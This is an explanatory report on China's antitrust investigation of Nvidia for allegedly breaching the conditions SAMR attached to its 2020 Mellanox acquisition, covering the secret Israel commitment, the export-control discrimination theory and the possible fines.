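# China's antitrust investigation of Nvidia over the Mellanox deal conditions

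## The conditions China attached to the Mellanox purchase

In December 2024 China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), opened an investigation into the American chipmaker Nvidia. SAMR suspected Nvidia of breaking China's Anti-Monopoly Law and the conditions SAMR had set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox Technologies, an Israeli networking company, in April 2020. In September 2025 SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated those conditions, as Chan (2025) reported in *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*. SAMR had published five of the seven conditions and withheld two. An account of what Nvidia had promised privately emerged only in December 2026, in testimony to the US Congress.

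### Nvidia, Mellanox and the need for Chinese approval

Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally made for computer games. Data centres now use them as accelerators, because a GPU performs thousands of small calculations at once and training an AI model consists largely of such calculations. One GPU is far too slow to train a large model, so engineers divide the work among hundreds or thousands of them in many servers. The GPUs must continually exchange partial results, and a slow network leaves these expensive processors idle.

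Mellanox started in Israel in 1999 and had headquarters in Yokneam and in Sunnyvale, California. It made networking equipment for Ethernet, the usual standard for computer networks, and for InfiniBand, a faster one common in supercomputers. Its customers included Amazon, Microsoft and Google and, in China, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Tencent, according to Caixin's *Beijing Puts Strings on Approval for Nvidia's $6.9 Billion Deal* (2020). Globes' *To buy Mellanox, Nvidia made covert China deal* (2026) puts Mellanox's Chinese revenue in 2019 at $372 million, out of about $1.3 billion in all.

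Nvidia announced on 11 March 2019 that it would buy Mellanox for $125 a share in cash, or $6.9 billion, according to its press release in AIwire (2020). Neither company was Chinese, but both sold in China, so the deal needed SAMR's approval. A foreign company planning an acquisition must notify the Chinese authorities if its sales in China and worldwide pass set thresholds, the Beijing competition-law specialist Wei Shilin told the *Global Times* (Ni Hao 倪浩, 2024, *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查*). The United States, the European Union, Mexico and Israel also had to clear the deal. By the end of 2019 only China's approval was missing, and the companies had until 10 June 2020 to get it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's client note *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020).

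SAMR took almost a year to approve the deal. It received the filing on 24 April 2019 (Akin Gump gives 21 April) and formally accepted it in August. In February 2020, as the review period was running out, the companies withdrew the filing and resubmitted it, which started a new review period. They offered their final commitments on 10 April, and SAMR approved the deal on 16 April. Akin Gump thought this was faster than many in the industry had expected, since Qualcomm's attempt to buy another chipmaker, NXP, had spent about 18 months in Chinese review. One reason it gives is that Nvidia had an incentive to offer very strong commitments early.

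Nvidia received a conditional approval, which permits a merger only while the companies keep stated commitments. The companies propose the commitments, and SAMR decides whether they are enough. Some conditional approvals require a company to sell part of its business, but the published conditions for this deal govern conduct instead, so compliance can be questioned for as long as they last.

### What SAMR was worried about

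SAMR's objection was based on what competition lawyers call conglomerate effects, where a company that dominates one market may use that position to win a neighbouring one. Nvidia and Mellanox did not compete with each other, but an AI data centre needs both accelerators and a network to connect them. Both companies had very high shares of their markets, according to the SAMR figures that Akin Gump reports.

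| Market | Company | Share worldwide | Share in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU accelerators | Nvidia | 90–95% | 95–100% |
| Dedicated network interconnection equipment | Mellanox | 55–60% | 80–85% |
| High-speed Ethernet adapters | Mellanox | 60–65% | 65–70% |

*An Overview of Recent FRAND Remedies in China*, by the lawyers Bai, Man and Yan (2022), lists four ways SAMR thought the merged company could exploit these shares. It could refuse to sell GPUs to customers who did not also buy its networking gear, or refuse to supply some customers at all. It could make its products work badly with other firms' equipment. It could also misuse rivals' confidential information. Makers of competing network hardware have to share technical details with Nvidia for their products to run well with its GPUs, and after the merger Nvidia would be their competitor.

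Not all customers saw forced bundling as the most likely danger. A senior executive at a cloud provider told Caixin that both firms' products were selling well enough without it. The executive expected the merger to affect price negotiations, because Nvidia already bargained harder than Mellanox and buyers would have few alternatives in the short run.

### The five published conditions

The conditions appear in SAMR's Announcement No. 16 of 2020, and four of the five answer the worries above quite directly.

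The ban on forced bundling covers sales of Nvidia's GPU accelerators and Mellanox's high-speed networking devices in China. Nvidia may not force customers to buy the two together by any means, or attach other unreasonable terms to a sale. It may not obstruct customers who want to buy or use either product alone. In the wording that Ni takes from SAMR's notice, it also may not discriminate against those customers in service, price or software functions. Without the rule against discrimination, a company could comply with the ban on bundling and still make the separate purchase so unattractive that nobody chooses it.

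The supply condition has mattered most since. Nvidia must continue to supply China with its GPU accelerators, Mellanox's high-speed networking devices and the related software and accessories on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms. According to Bai and colleagues, this means Nvidia must honour existing contracts and keep its service at least as good as before the merger. It may not refuse, restrict or delay supply, or discriminate among customers in price, delivery or after-sales service. In practice, they write, SAMR judges whether terms are FRAND by comparing them with what the same customers got earlier and what similar customers get now.

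The supply condition also requires Nvidia to give customers, distributors and equipment makers the opportunity to buy and stockpile its accelerators and Mellanox's networking equipment. Bai and colleagues describe the amount as enough for one year's consumption, while Akin Gump writes of stockpiling "for a period of up to one year", which could mean something different. Akin Gump knew of no earlier case in which SAMR had demanded this, and believed that SAMR was partly guarding against a future tightening of US export controls, the rules that require a licence to sell certain technology to China. This is an inference by outside lawyers, but it is plausible because a possible embargo gives customers more reason than a merger does to hold a year's stock of chips.

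The interoperability condition requires Nvidia's accelerators and Mellanox's devices to keep working with third parties' equipment. This allows a Chinese data centre to connect Nvidia GPUs through another firm's network, or to use a Mellanox network to connect another firm's processors.

The open-source condition requires Nvidia to maintain Mellanox's commitment to keep two kinds of communication software for Mellanox devices open source, meaning that anyone may read, use and adapt the code. Point-to-point software carries data from one processor to another, and collective software coordinates exchanges among many processors, for example when they must add up their partial results. Yicai Global's *China Signs Off on Nvidia's USD6.9 Billion Mellanox Deal* describes the condition more broadly, as a duty to open the software that Mellanox uses in its devices. Akin Gump again saw export controls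 as part of the background, and called the requirement uncommon in SAMR's earlier decisions.

The last published condition protects rivals' information. Nvidia must sign confidentiality agreements with other makers of accelerators and networking equipment, store those companies' information separately and train its staff in handling it. It must also keep its GPU accelerator staff apart from its networking staff, with no exchange of confidential information between them. Akin Gump pointed out that this goes well beyond protecting confidential information and comes close to making Nvidia run Mellanox's business as an independent operation, which SAMR did not formally demand.

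US export controls can forbid a sale that the supply condition requires, so it matters whether any of the conditions make an exception for foreign law. Neither Akin Gump nor Bai and colleagues mention one. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because both summarise the decision and could easily have left out a qualification in its text. The withheld conditions could also be relevant.

SAMR can check compliance itself or through a monitoring trustee, an outside firm that oversees the commitments. If the company breaks them, SAMR can act under the Anti-Monopoly Law. Bai and colleagues doubt that this monitoring works well for supply commitments. The trustees are usually law or accounting firms, which are poorly placed to judge whether two semiconductor contracts offer equivalent terms, and SAMR also lacks the expertise and resources to judge this. Wei made a similar point to Ni, that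 supervising a high-tech company's conduct is hard and that this leaves Nvidia a good deal of room in how it carries out its promises.

### How the conditions end

The conditions took effect on 16 April 2020 and have no fixed end date. Nvidia must comply with them until SAMR lifts them. According to Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation has launched further antitrust investigations* (2025), Nvidia may apply for their removal after six years, and SAMR then decides based on the application and the state of competition in the market. Akin Gump's phrase "six-year term" is therefore easy to misread, because the six years are the period before Nvidia may apply.

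The conditions' term was long by SAMR's standards. Of the 21 mergers that China had approved conditionally in the previous five years, Akin Gump counted only two with longer terms, both ten years. The other 18 had terms of two to five years. The firm thought the length probably reflected SAMR's point in its decision that new entrants to this industry need a great deal of money and time for research and trial production.

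Nvidia has been free to apply since April 2026, but it is not publicly known whether it has. Any application would go to the same agency that announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia was in breach.

### The two withheld conditions

SAMR withheld the content of two of the seven conditions as confidential. Akin Gump had never seen a redaction in a Chinese merger decision before. In May 2020, the firm tentatively attributed the redactions to national security, reasoning that some of Mellanox's supercomputing customers surely had military connections. It also mentioned an unsubstantiated rumour that the negotiations had touched on keeping the two companies' research and development separate.

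The subject came up again on 2 December 2026, when Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave a closed-door interview to two committees of the US House of Representatives. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs one of them, issued a statement the same day. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar: NVIDIA's Top Lawyer Deepens National Security Concerns* (2026) says Teter revealed a "secret agreement" with the Chinese Communist Party in which Nvidia, to be allowed to buy Mellanox, promised not to "onshore critical technology", meaning bring it to the United States. Reuters' *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026) noted that Moolenaar did not say what the technology was, where it had to stay or whether the promise was still in force. Nvidia declined to comment.

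Five days later the committees published the transcript, which runs to 183 pages, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release transcript of Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter interview* (2026). The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026) notes that Teter spoke under oath. He testified that Nvidia had agreed to keep Mellanox's engineering operations and staff in Israel, according to the Associated Press report *Nvidia agreed to 'non public' conditions with China to get key technology* (2026), carried by ABC News. He believed that Chinese regulators feared a move to the United States because it could cut off Chinese customers' access to Mellanox's technology. He added that Nvidia already planned to keep the operation there in Israel. He also objected to the word "confidential", preferring "non-public".

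Moolenaar and Teter agree that, to win China's approval, Nvidia made an unpublished promise that kept part of Mellanox out of the United States, but they differ on which part. Moolenaar's phrase "critical technology" could cover designs, patents or factories, and trade experts in China Money Network's *Nvidia's China Deal Kept From U.S. Investors Raises National Security Questions* (2026) took it to mean production. Teter spoke of engineers and their work. Moolenaar's wording could also suggest that Nvidia gave up bringing something to America, but by Teter's account it never intended to.

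Some older evidence supports Teter's account. In March 2019, about two weeks after the announcement and before the filing in China, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters at Mellanox's Israeli headquarters that there would be "absolutely no layoffs" and that Nvidia would continue to invest in the company. Although he was promising to keep jobs, not necessarily to keep them in Israel, the promise fits Teter's account better than it fits a plan to relocate. The motive that Teter ascribes to the Chinese regulators is also credible. In April 2020 an American semiconductor expert told Caixin that Mellanox's products might stay off US restriction lists because the research took place in Israel.

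Even if the promise was easy for Nvidia to make, it could restrict the company later, because it turned a business plan that Nvidia could have changed at will into an obligation to a foreign regulator. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, made roughly this complaint when he told reporters that a deal giving China leverage over Nvidia is a security problem for the United States. China Money Network reprinted his remarks.

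The agreement described in CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* (2026) was only partly secret. According to CBS, it helped state-controlled Chinese companies get around US export controls and buy thousands of Nvidia's chips. In 2020, SAMR published the promise to keep supplying China, and Caixin reported within two days of the approval that there were two more conditions, whose content was confidential.

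SAMR has not confirmed that the Israeli commitment is one of the two withheld conditions, and Reuters could not establish this on 3 December. The later Associated Press report makes it likely, since it describes the concession as redacted in documents. Globes also counts the commitment as one of the two, but attributes this to Moolenaar, whose 2 December statement does not mention the withheld conditions. If it is one of the two, the six-year rule should apply to it and Nvidia would still be bound to keep the engineers in Israel, because Akin Gump describes the rule as covering every commitment in the package. None of these accounts gives the exact wording of the promise or describes the other withheld condition.

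## What SAMR says Nvidia did wrong, and Nvidia's reply

SAMR made public statements about the case in December 2024 and September 2025, but neither described anything Nvidia had done. Most of what is known about the alleged violation comes from Nvidia, which has told investors that SAMR objects to the weaker chips the company offered in China to comply with US export controls.

### The two announcements

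On 9 December 2024 SAMR announced that it had opened an investigation into Nvidia for suspected violations of the Anti-Monopoly Law and of the 2020 announcement approving the Mellanox purchase with conditions. The wording that Ni reproduces gives no further explanation. *Chinese regulator opens probe into Nvidia for breaking anti-monopoly law* (Cheng, 2024), published in the state-run China Daily, refers to "suspected monopolistic behaviors". This is looser than SAMR's wording, because a company can break a merger condition, for example by failing to keep two groups of staff apart, without doing anything most people would call monopolistic.

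SAMR's statement of 15 September 2025 was one sentence long, according to Chan. Zhitong's *State Administration for Market Regulation* (2025) gives an English translation. SAMR announced that a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia violated the same law and the same 2020 announcement, and that it had "decided to conduct further investigations in accordance with the law".

A preliminary finding is a conclusion that the agency reaches partway through a case. It goes further than the suspicion of December 2024, but it imposes nothing on the company, and SAMR still has to make a final decision. Some press reports were unclear about this. Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) reported that China had ruled that Nvidia "violated anti-monopoly laws with a high-profile 2020 deal". SAMR had not issued a ruling in the usual sense. It had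 approved the deal, and the dispute is about whether Nvidia kept its promises afterwards.

SAMR gave outsiders little basis for judging its finding. It did not describe the conduct, say when it took place, cite evidence or mention a penalty. It also did not say which of the seven conditions Nvidia had broken. Two of them have not been made public, and the alleged violation could involve one of those.

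It is also unclear whether SAMR found one violation or two. Breaking a merger condition itself breaches the Anti-Monopoly Law, so SAMR may have cited both the law and the 2020 announcement for the same conduct. However, the law also forbids abuse of a dominant market position, and Nvidia had almost the whole Chinese market for GPU accelerators in 2020, so a separate abuse charge is possible.

### Nvidia's account of the charge

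Nvidia has covered the Chinese case in its quarterly reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Form 10-Q) since at least the spring of 2025. In its report for the quarter to 27 April 2025, Nvidia wrote that Chinese regulators had asked about its sales, its efforts to supply China and its fulfilment of the Mellanox commitments. It added that they were investigating whether its compliance with US export controls "discriminates unfairly against customers in the China market".

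Nvidia changed this passage after SAMR's September statement. In its report of 19 November 2025, Nvidia wrote that the regulators had "published their preliminary finding". According to Nvidia, the finding was that the company had discriminated unfairly against customers in China by offering them the "degraded products" that US export controls required, and had therefore violated the terms of the approval.

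The theory has not changed since. It appears in the February 2026 annual report, according to the summary in Game Industry Library's *Nvidia 10-K FY2025* (2026). Nvidia repeats the November sentence word for word in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 26 April and its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 26 July, filed on 26 August. The August report was still the latest on 5 December 2026, when Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* that Nvidia had missed the deadline for the next one.

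Calling this reasoning "published" is misleading, because the one-sentence preliminary finding that SAMR released does not mention export controls, weaker products or discrimination. Nvidia probably learned of the reasoning, or worked it out, from its private dealings with the regulator. The company described the same theory months before the finding, and it has reported receiving broad requests for information from competition authorities in several places, including China.

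Nvidia's account deserves some weight because the company is a party to the case and could be sued if it misled investors about a serious risk. But it also has an interest in presenting the case as punishment for obeying American law. Its repetition of the account across reports adds little, since companies routinely copy such passages from one report to the next. Nvidia treats the matter as unfinished and describes what could happen "if regulators conclude" that it failed to fulfil the terms.

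Nvidia's statements to the press have been short. After the investigation opened in December 2024, Nvidia told Caixin that it competes on merit (Caixin Global, *China escalates antitrust scrutiny of Nvidia over Mellanox deal*, 2025). This would answer a complaint about unfair competition but barely addresses one about supply. In September 2025, a spokesperson said that Nvidia complied with the law in all respects and would keep cooperating with government agencies as they evaluated the effect of export controls on competition. The reference to export controls is consistent with what Nvidia tells investors.

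### The weaker chips

The US government has changed its rules on Nvidia's sales to China several times since the 2020 approval. The dates below come from Nvidia's reports.

| Date | US measure | Main Nvidia data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Licence requirement for exports to China | A100, H100 |
| October 2023 | Wider licence requirement, based on performance thresholds | A800, H800 and others, as well as the A100 and H100 |
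| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 and chips with similar bandwidth | H20 |
| From August 2025 | Licences for some sales to certain Chinese customers | H20 |
| From February 2026 | Licences for small sales to specific Chinese customers | H200 |

The A800 and H800 were reduced-performance versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made for China to stay within the 2022 limits. The 2023 rules also restricted these chips, and Nvidia then offered the still more limited H20. The US government looks at several measures of a chip, including its total processing performance, how fast it reads and writes memory, and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia can therefore bring a chip under the limits by slowing its connections as well as its calculations.

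### Does the argument work?

Nvidia gives the theory in a single sentence. Spelled out, the argument seems to be this:

1. Nvidia had a duty to supply China on non-discriminatory terms.
2. Nvidia sold China weaker chips than it sold elsewhere.
3. Selling China weaker chips is discrimination of the kind that the duty forbids.
4. An order from a foreign government does not excuse it.

If all of this is true, Nvidia broke the supply condition.

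Nvidia clearly had a duty of this kind, because SAMR published it. It is less clear which customers' treatment SAMR should compare. If the ban on discriminating among customers covers only those in China, Nvidia could comply by offering all of them the same weaker chip. The theory therefore depends on comparing customers in China with customers abroad, which the summary by Bai and colleagues neither mentions nor rules out.

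The claim about weaker chips is the easiest to accept, and Nvidia does not dispute it. But the export rules that Nvidia lists begin in August 2022, more than two years after the conditions took effect, so the claim cannot explain a violation before then. The October 2023 rules also applied to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, among others, so Chinese customers were worse off than American ones but not worse off than everyone else.

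It is more doubtful that this amounts to discrimination. Competition lawyers generally use the word for treating comparable customers differently without a good reason. A Chinese cloud company and an American one may want the same chip for the same work, but Nvidia can sell freely only to the American one. Nvidia also had little to gain from treating them differently. The H20 licence requirement alone led to a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations. Selling weaker GPUs also does not obviously help Nvidia win the networking market, which was SAMR's worry in 2020.

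SAMR could reply that the supply condition is about what customers receive, whatever the supplier's motive. It could also argue more simply that the condition forbids Nvidia to refuse or restrict supply, and Nvidia did stop selling its best chips freely in China. It is a little odd that Nvidia reports a charge of discrimination but not one of refusal. Perhaps SAMR is making both arguments and Nvidia has condensed them.

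Nvidia's main reply is that it had to obey US export controls. Violating them can bring criminal penalties, and Nvidia argues that no regulator can reasonably expect a company to commit a crime in its own country to keep a commercial promise. But Nvidia accepted the conditions to get a deal it wanted, at a time when tighter export controls were foreseeable, so one could conclude that it took on the risk. The stockpiling rule helps Nvidia, though, because it suggests that SAMR also thought supply might stop.

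The lawyers' summaries of the decision mention no exception for foreign law. If the text itself contains one, that would probably settle this point in Nvidia's favour.

Nvidia slightly overstates its case when it writes that US controls "required" it to offer degraded products. The controls stopped it from exporting stronger chips without a licence, and it could have exported nothing, though that would fit even worse with a duty to keep supplying China. Without licences, selling its best chips would break US law, selling weaker ones could bring a charge of discrimination, and selling none could bring a charge of refusal to supply. Nvidia also could not apply to have the conditions removed until April 2026. This is a strong argument that punishing Nvidia would be unfair, but it may not be a defence in Chinese law, and SAMR has not publicly addressed that question.

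### Four hard cases

Since August 2022 Nvidia has needed a licence to export the H100 to China. Chinese customers plainly cannot buy the chip as American customers can, so the charge depends almost entirely on whether a foreign government's order excuses Nvidia. Because a licence requirement is not a complete ban, Nvidia's defence would be stronger if it had applied for licences and the US government had refused them than if it had gone straight to designing a weaker product.

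Suppose a full chip does 100 units of work and costs $30,000, while the weaker Chinese version does 40 units and costs $12,000 (these numbers are invented). Both cost $300 per unit of work, so it is hard to say that Nvidia discriminates on price. A customer could replace 1,000 full chips with 2,500 weaker ones and get the same work for the same $30 million.

The customer would still be worse off because it would need more servers and electricity, and the larger number of chips would have to exchange data over a larger network, which could slow AI training. It might also buy more networking equipment from Nvidia, which is closer to what worried SAMR in 2020. Proportionate pricing would therefore answer only a complaint about price, and Nvidia's phrase "degraded products" suggests that SAMR's complaint is about the product.

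Under the H200 licences, the chips must enter the United States for inspection before they go to China, and the US government charges a 25% tariff on entry. If Nvidia added the tariff to the price, Chinese customers would pay more than others for the same chip, a difference that the supply condition expressly covers. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia warned that it might be unable to pass on all or any of the tariff. By August, it reported that it had been unable to pass on any of it and did not expect to. By Nvidia's account, then, the tariff does not raise the price for Chinese customers.

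The H200 licences create a different problem. They cover only specific Chinese customers, so one company in China can buy the chip while a competitor cannot. This is discrimination even if SAMR compares only customers within China. Nvidia could answer that the US government decides who gets a licence, although Nvidia presumably has some influence by choosing which customers to apply for. The preliminary finding cannot have covered this, because the US government granted the first H200 licences five months later, but SAMR could still consider it in the further investigation.

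In November 2025 Nvidia reported that US officials also expected to receive 15% or more of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but had not issued a regulation requiring it.

Chinese authorities discourage companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in the chip, according to Caixin Global. Nvidia links these suspicions to US proposals for mandatory features in its chips, and denies that the H20 has built-in vulnerabilities. In August the US government began licensing H20 sales. By November Nvidia had earned only about $50 million under those licences, and it later wrote that the Chinese government had restricted the sales.

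Nvidia reported in August 2026 that Chinese restrictions had also kept its H200 shipments to a fraction of what its licences allowed. Those shipments made up less than 1% of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, or less than $890 million. Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 inventory and purchase obligations.

The supply condition requires Nvidia to offer its products but cannot oblige anyone to buy them, so SAMR would have a weak case if it blamed Nvidia for sales that other parts of the Chinese government had prevented. But Chinese restrictions do not explain why customers could not freely buy the A100 or H100 in earlier years. If the theory is right, it probably best fits the period from August 2022 to July 2025.

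### Other conditions that could be involved

Nvidia's account points to the supply condition, but no public evidence shows which conditions SAMR believes Nvidia broke. The ban on forced bundling, which has its own rule against discrimination, is another possibility. A violation of that rule would be unrelated to export controls, so Nvidia could not cite US law as a defense.

SAMR could also have found a problem with interoperability or the handling of rivals' information. Zhitong's *NVIDIA is suspected of violating antitrust laws* (2024) mentions a requirement that Mellanox give competitors information within 90 days of offering a new product. A missed deadline would be much easier to prove than unfair terms of supply. The rule keeping Nvidia's GPU and networking staff separate would be harder to check from outside. Nvidia reports its computing and networking businesses to investors as one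 segment, but this accounting treatment does not show that the staff exchanged rivals' secrets.

One slight hint that networking matters in the case is that, since at least the spring of 2025, Nvidia has warned investors that the Chinese regulators could issue orders about its "networking business, products, and services". SAMR might be looking at how Nvidia sells the equipment it acquired with Mellanox. The warning might equally be an ordinary precaution by Nvidia's lawyers, since the conditions come from the purchase of a networking company.

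## The penalties Chinese law allows

For a breach of merger conditions, SAMR can fine a company up to 10% of a year's sales if the merger harms or might harm competition. If the merger has no such effect, the maximum is 5 million yuan, about $700,000. For Nvidia, the higher cap would be nearly 3,000 times the lower one, even if only its sales in China were counted.

### Which articles apply

The National People's Congress' *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) has no article specifically about breaking merger conditions. The closest is Article 58, which punishes companies that unlawfully implement a "concentration", meaning a merger or an acquisition of control. Read alone, Article 58 fits an unapproved merger better than an approved one whose buyer later broke the conditions.

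SAMR's merger review rules, the *Provisions on the Review of Concentrations of Undertakings* (2023), fill the gap. Article 56 classes violating a review decision as an unlawful merger, along with merging without notifying SAMR or before it approves. Article 66 applies Article 58 of the law to unlawful mergers. *China Introduces New Rules on Merger Control* (2024), a note by the law firm Fangda Partners, also lists breaking a conditional approval among the breaches of the merger rules.

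Abuse of a dominant market position is a different offence with its own penalties, in Article 57.

| | Merger breach, actual or possible harm to competition | Merger breach, no such harm | Abuse of dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Up to 10% of the previous year's sales | Up to 5 million yuan | 1–10% of the previous year's sales |
| Confiscation of illegal gains | No | No | Yes |
| Main order | Restore the situation before the merger | None specified | Stop the violation |

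Nvidia could more easily justify its conduct under the abuse rules. Article 22 bars a dominant company from refusing to deal, or from treating customers in equal conditions differently, "without justifiable reasons". Nvidia could argue that US export controls are such a reason. Article 58 has no similar wording. But Nvidia would struggle to deny that it was dominant, because the law presumes that a company with half the market is dominant, and Nvidia had at least 95% of China's GPU accelerator market in 2020.

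SAMR seems to be using its procedure for merger cases. Under Article 60 of its rules, it first conducts a preliminary investigation into whether a company implemented a merger unlawfully. If it finds that the company did, it must investigate further. SAMR's September 2025 statement followed this sequence closely, though SAMR could still bring a separate abuse charge.

### How SAMR would choose between the caps

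In the further investigation, SAMR has to assess whether the merger restricts or may restrict competition. It could therefore have concluded that Nvidia broke the conditions without having decided which cap applies.

The wording of Article 58 favours the higher cap, which applies if the merger itself, rather than the breach, could restrict competition. SAMR concluded in 2020 that this merger could, which is why it attached conditions.

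Nvidia could reply that the alleged breach did no harm of this kind, because selling weaker chips in China would have left more room for Chinese rivals. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) says that its effective exclusion from China's data-centre market helped competitors build larger groups of developers and customers. Even if this argument failed to secure the lower cap, it could reduce the fine, because Article 59 requires SAMR to consider the nature, gravity and duration of a violation and how far the company has removed its consequences.

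SAMR has 120 days to complete the further investigation, counted from when the company submits the required documents. Nvidia had 30 days to submit them after receiving written notice. If it received the notice on 15 September 2025 and used the full 30 days, SAMR's deadline was about 12 February 2026, but SAMR has announced no penalty. These time limits may be a poor guide to this case, since the preliminary stage took nine months, although the rules allow 30 days for the company's documents and 30 for SAMR's assessment.

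Article 63 allows SAMR to impose two to five times the usual fine, but only if a violation involves extremely serious circumstances, an extremely bad impact and extremely serious consequences. Han Kun Law Offices (2022) reads this as allowing a fine of up to 50% of the previous year's sales for an illegal merger that may restrict competition. The same multiplier would raise the lower cap to 25 million yuan, or about $3.5 million.

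### Conduct before August 2022

These caps date from the amended law, which took effect on 1 August 2022. The old law capped the fine for an unlawful merger at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, whether or not the merger harmed competition. It also had no multiplier (Hunan Daily, 2022).

The date of the conduct could therefore determine whether a fine is large enough to matter to Nvidia. Nvidia says the violation consists of complying with US export controls, and the controls it lists began in August 2022, so all of that conduct would come under the new caps. If SAMR had found that Nvidia forced customers to buy bundles in 2021, the limit would probably be 500,000 yuan, because Chinese authorities normally apply the law in force when the conduct occurred.

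A violation that began before the amendment and continued after it would be harder to classify. SAMR could treat it as one continuing breach and apply the new law. Nvidia could argue that Article 58 punishes the implementation of a merger, and that it implemented this one in April 2020. This argument is rather weak, because SAMR's rules treat violating the review decision as a separate breach, which Nvidia could commit long after the deal closed.

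The date would matter much less for abuse of dominance, because the old law already allowed fines of 1–10% of sales. Chinese authorities had imposed a very large fine under that law on the American chipmaker Qualcomm.

### Ten per cent of what?

Press reports in September 2025 usually gave the maximum fine as 10% of Nvidia's sales in China. TrendForce's *Beijing Says NVIDIA Violated Anti-Monopoly Law* (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *China accuses Nvidia of anti-monopoly law violations, raising prospect of heavy fines* both put this figure in their headlines. But the law refers only to "turnover in the previous year", without specifying whether this means Chinese or worldwide sales, or which event the year must precede.

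A fine based on worldwide sales would be about 11 times as large as one based on Chinese sales. *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's accounts, reports worldwide revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January 2026, with $19.7 billion of it from China including Hong Kong. A 10 per cent fine would be $21.6 billion if based on worldwide sales and $1.97 billion if based on Chinese sales. The maximum multiplier would raise those amounts to about $108 billion and $9.8 billion.

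Past fines support the reading that only sales in China count. In February 2015 the National Development and Reform Commission, which then enforced the rules on pricing abuses, fined Qualcomm 6.088 billion yuan (about $975 million), or 8% of its 2013 sales in China. The commission found that Qualcomm had abused its dominant position by charging unfairly high patent royalties, bundling patents and attaching unreasonable terms to chip sales. SAMR also used domestic sales in April 2021, when it fined the internet company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its 2019 sales in China, for abuse of dominance.

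Neither company had broken merger conditions, so these cases do not settle how SAMR would calculate a fine under Article 58. But the articles on abuse and mergers use the same phrase for the previous year's sales, and it would be odd for SAMR to interpret it differently in each. The wording could still allow a fine based on worldwide sales, though that would depart from these two prominent cases.

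It is less certain which year's sales SAMR would use. The commission opened the Qualcomm case in November 2013 and used sales from that year. SAMR opened the Alibaba case in December 2020 and used sales from the year before. Neither authority used the last full year before the fine. SAMR opened the Nvidia investigation in December 2024, so the year would be roughly Nvidia's fiscal 2024 under the Alibaba approach and fiscal 2025 under the Qualcomm approach.

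| Nvidia fiscal year | Ended | China revenue | 10% of China revenue | Worldwide revenue | 10% of worldwide revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $1.23 billion | $60.9 billion | $6.09 billion |
| 2025 | January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $2.50 billion | $130.5 billion | $13.0 billion |
| 2026 | January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $1.97 billion | $215.9 billion | $21.6 billion |

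On the Chinese reading, the normal maximum is between $1.2 billion and $2.5 billion. Qualcomm's rate of 8% would give about $1.0 billion to $2.0 billion. These fines would be large by Chinese standards but small next to Nvidia's operating income of about $130 billion in fiscal 2026.

SAMR might also count Chinese sales differently from Nvidia. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters, so its China figure can include chips that a Chinese company uses abroad and leave out chips that a foreign company buys for use in China. A regulator interested in the Chinese market might instead count sales by where the chips went.

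Choosing a later year could make the fine much smaller. When Nvidia published its fiscal 2026 results, its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China. The cap on the fine falls as Nvidia supplies less to China, even though SAMR would be fining it for failing to supply.

### Earlier fines for merger breaches

The closest precedent is a much smaller penalty than the Qualcomm fine. In March 2012, China's Ministry of Commerce, which reviewed mergers before SAMR, allowed the American company Western Digital to buy Hitachi's hard-disk business. One condition required Western Digital to run the business, HGST, separately. In December 2014 the ministry penalised Western Digital for breaking that condition, in one of the first merger penalties it made public, according to Hogan Lovells' *MOFCOM makes public for the first time decisions finding violations*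 (2014).

Western Digital (2014) announced that it would pay 600,000 yuan, about $100,000, for two breaches. One concerned a department that included several former HGST employees, and the other concerned the ownership of a subsidiary. The company also had to reorganise the department and change the subsidiary's structure, which it described as immaterial changes. The case is closer to a possible charge that Nvidia failed to keep its GPU and networking staff apart than to a charge about weaker chips.

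Western Digital's fine is a poor guide to what Nvidia might pay, because the ministry set it under the old cap of 500,000 yuan per unlawful merger, which applied even to large companies. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *China's antitrust enforcer imposes record fines on tech giants* (2021) reports that SAMR fined technology companies the full 500,000 yuan each for failing to notify deals that raised no competition concerns.

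Fines have risen since the amendment, but the published examples are still small. In June 2024 SAMR fined Shanghai Highly and Qingdao Haier Air Conditioning 1.5 million yuan each for setting up a joint venture without approval. It found no harm to competition. Conventus Law's *First publicly released sanction for gun-jumping under China's amended Anti-Monopoly Law* identifies this as the first published fine under the higher caps for gun-jumping, which means completing a deal before the regulator has approved it.

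SAMR issued trial guidance on setting fines for unlawful mergers in February 2025, two months after opening the Nvidia case. It first applied the guidance that July, fining Guangzhou Municipal Construction Group 1.75 million yuan, according to MLex's *China issues first gun-jumping fine under new merger-penalty guidelines* (2025).

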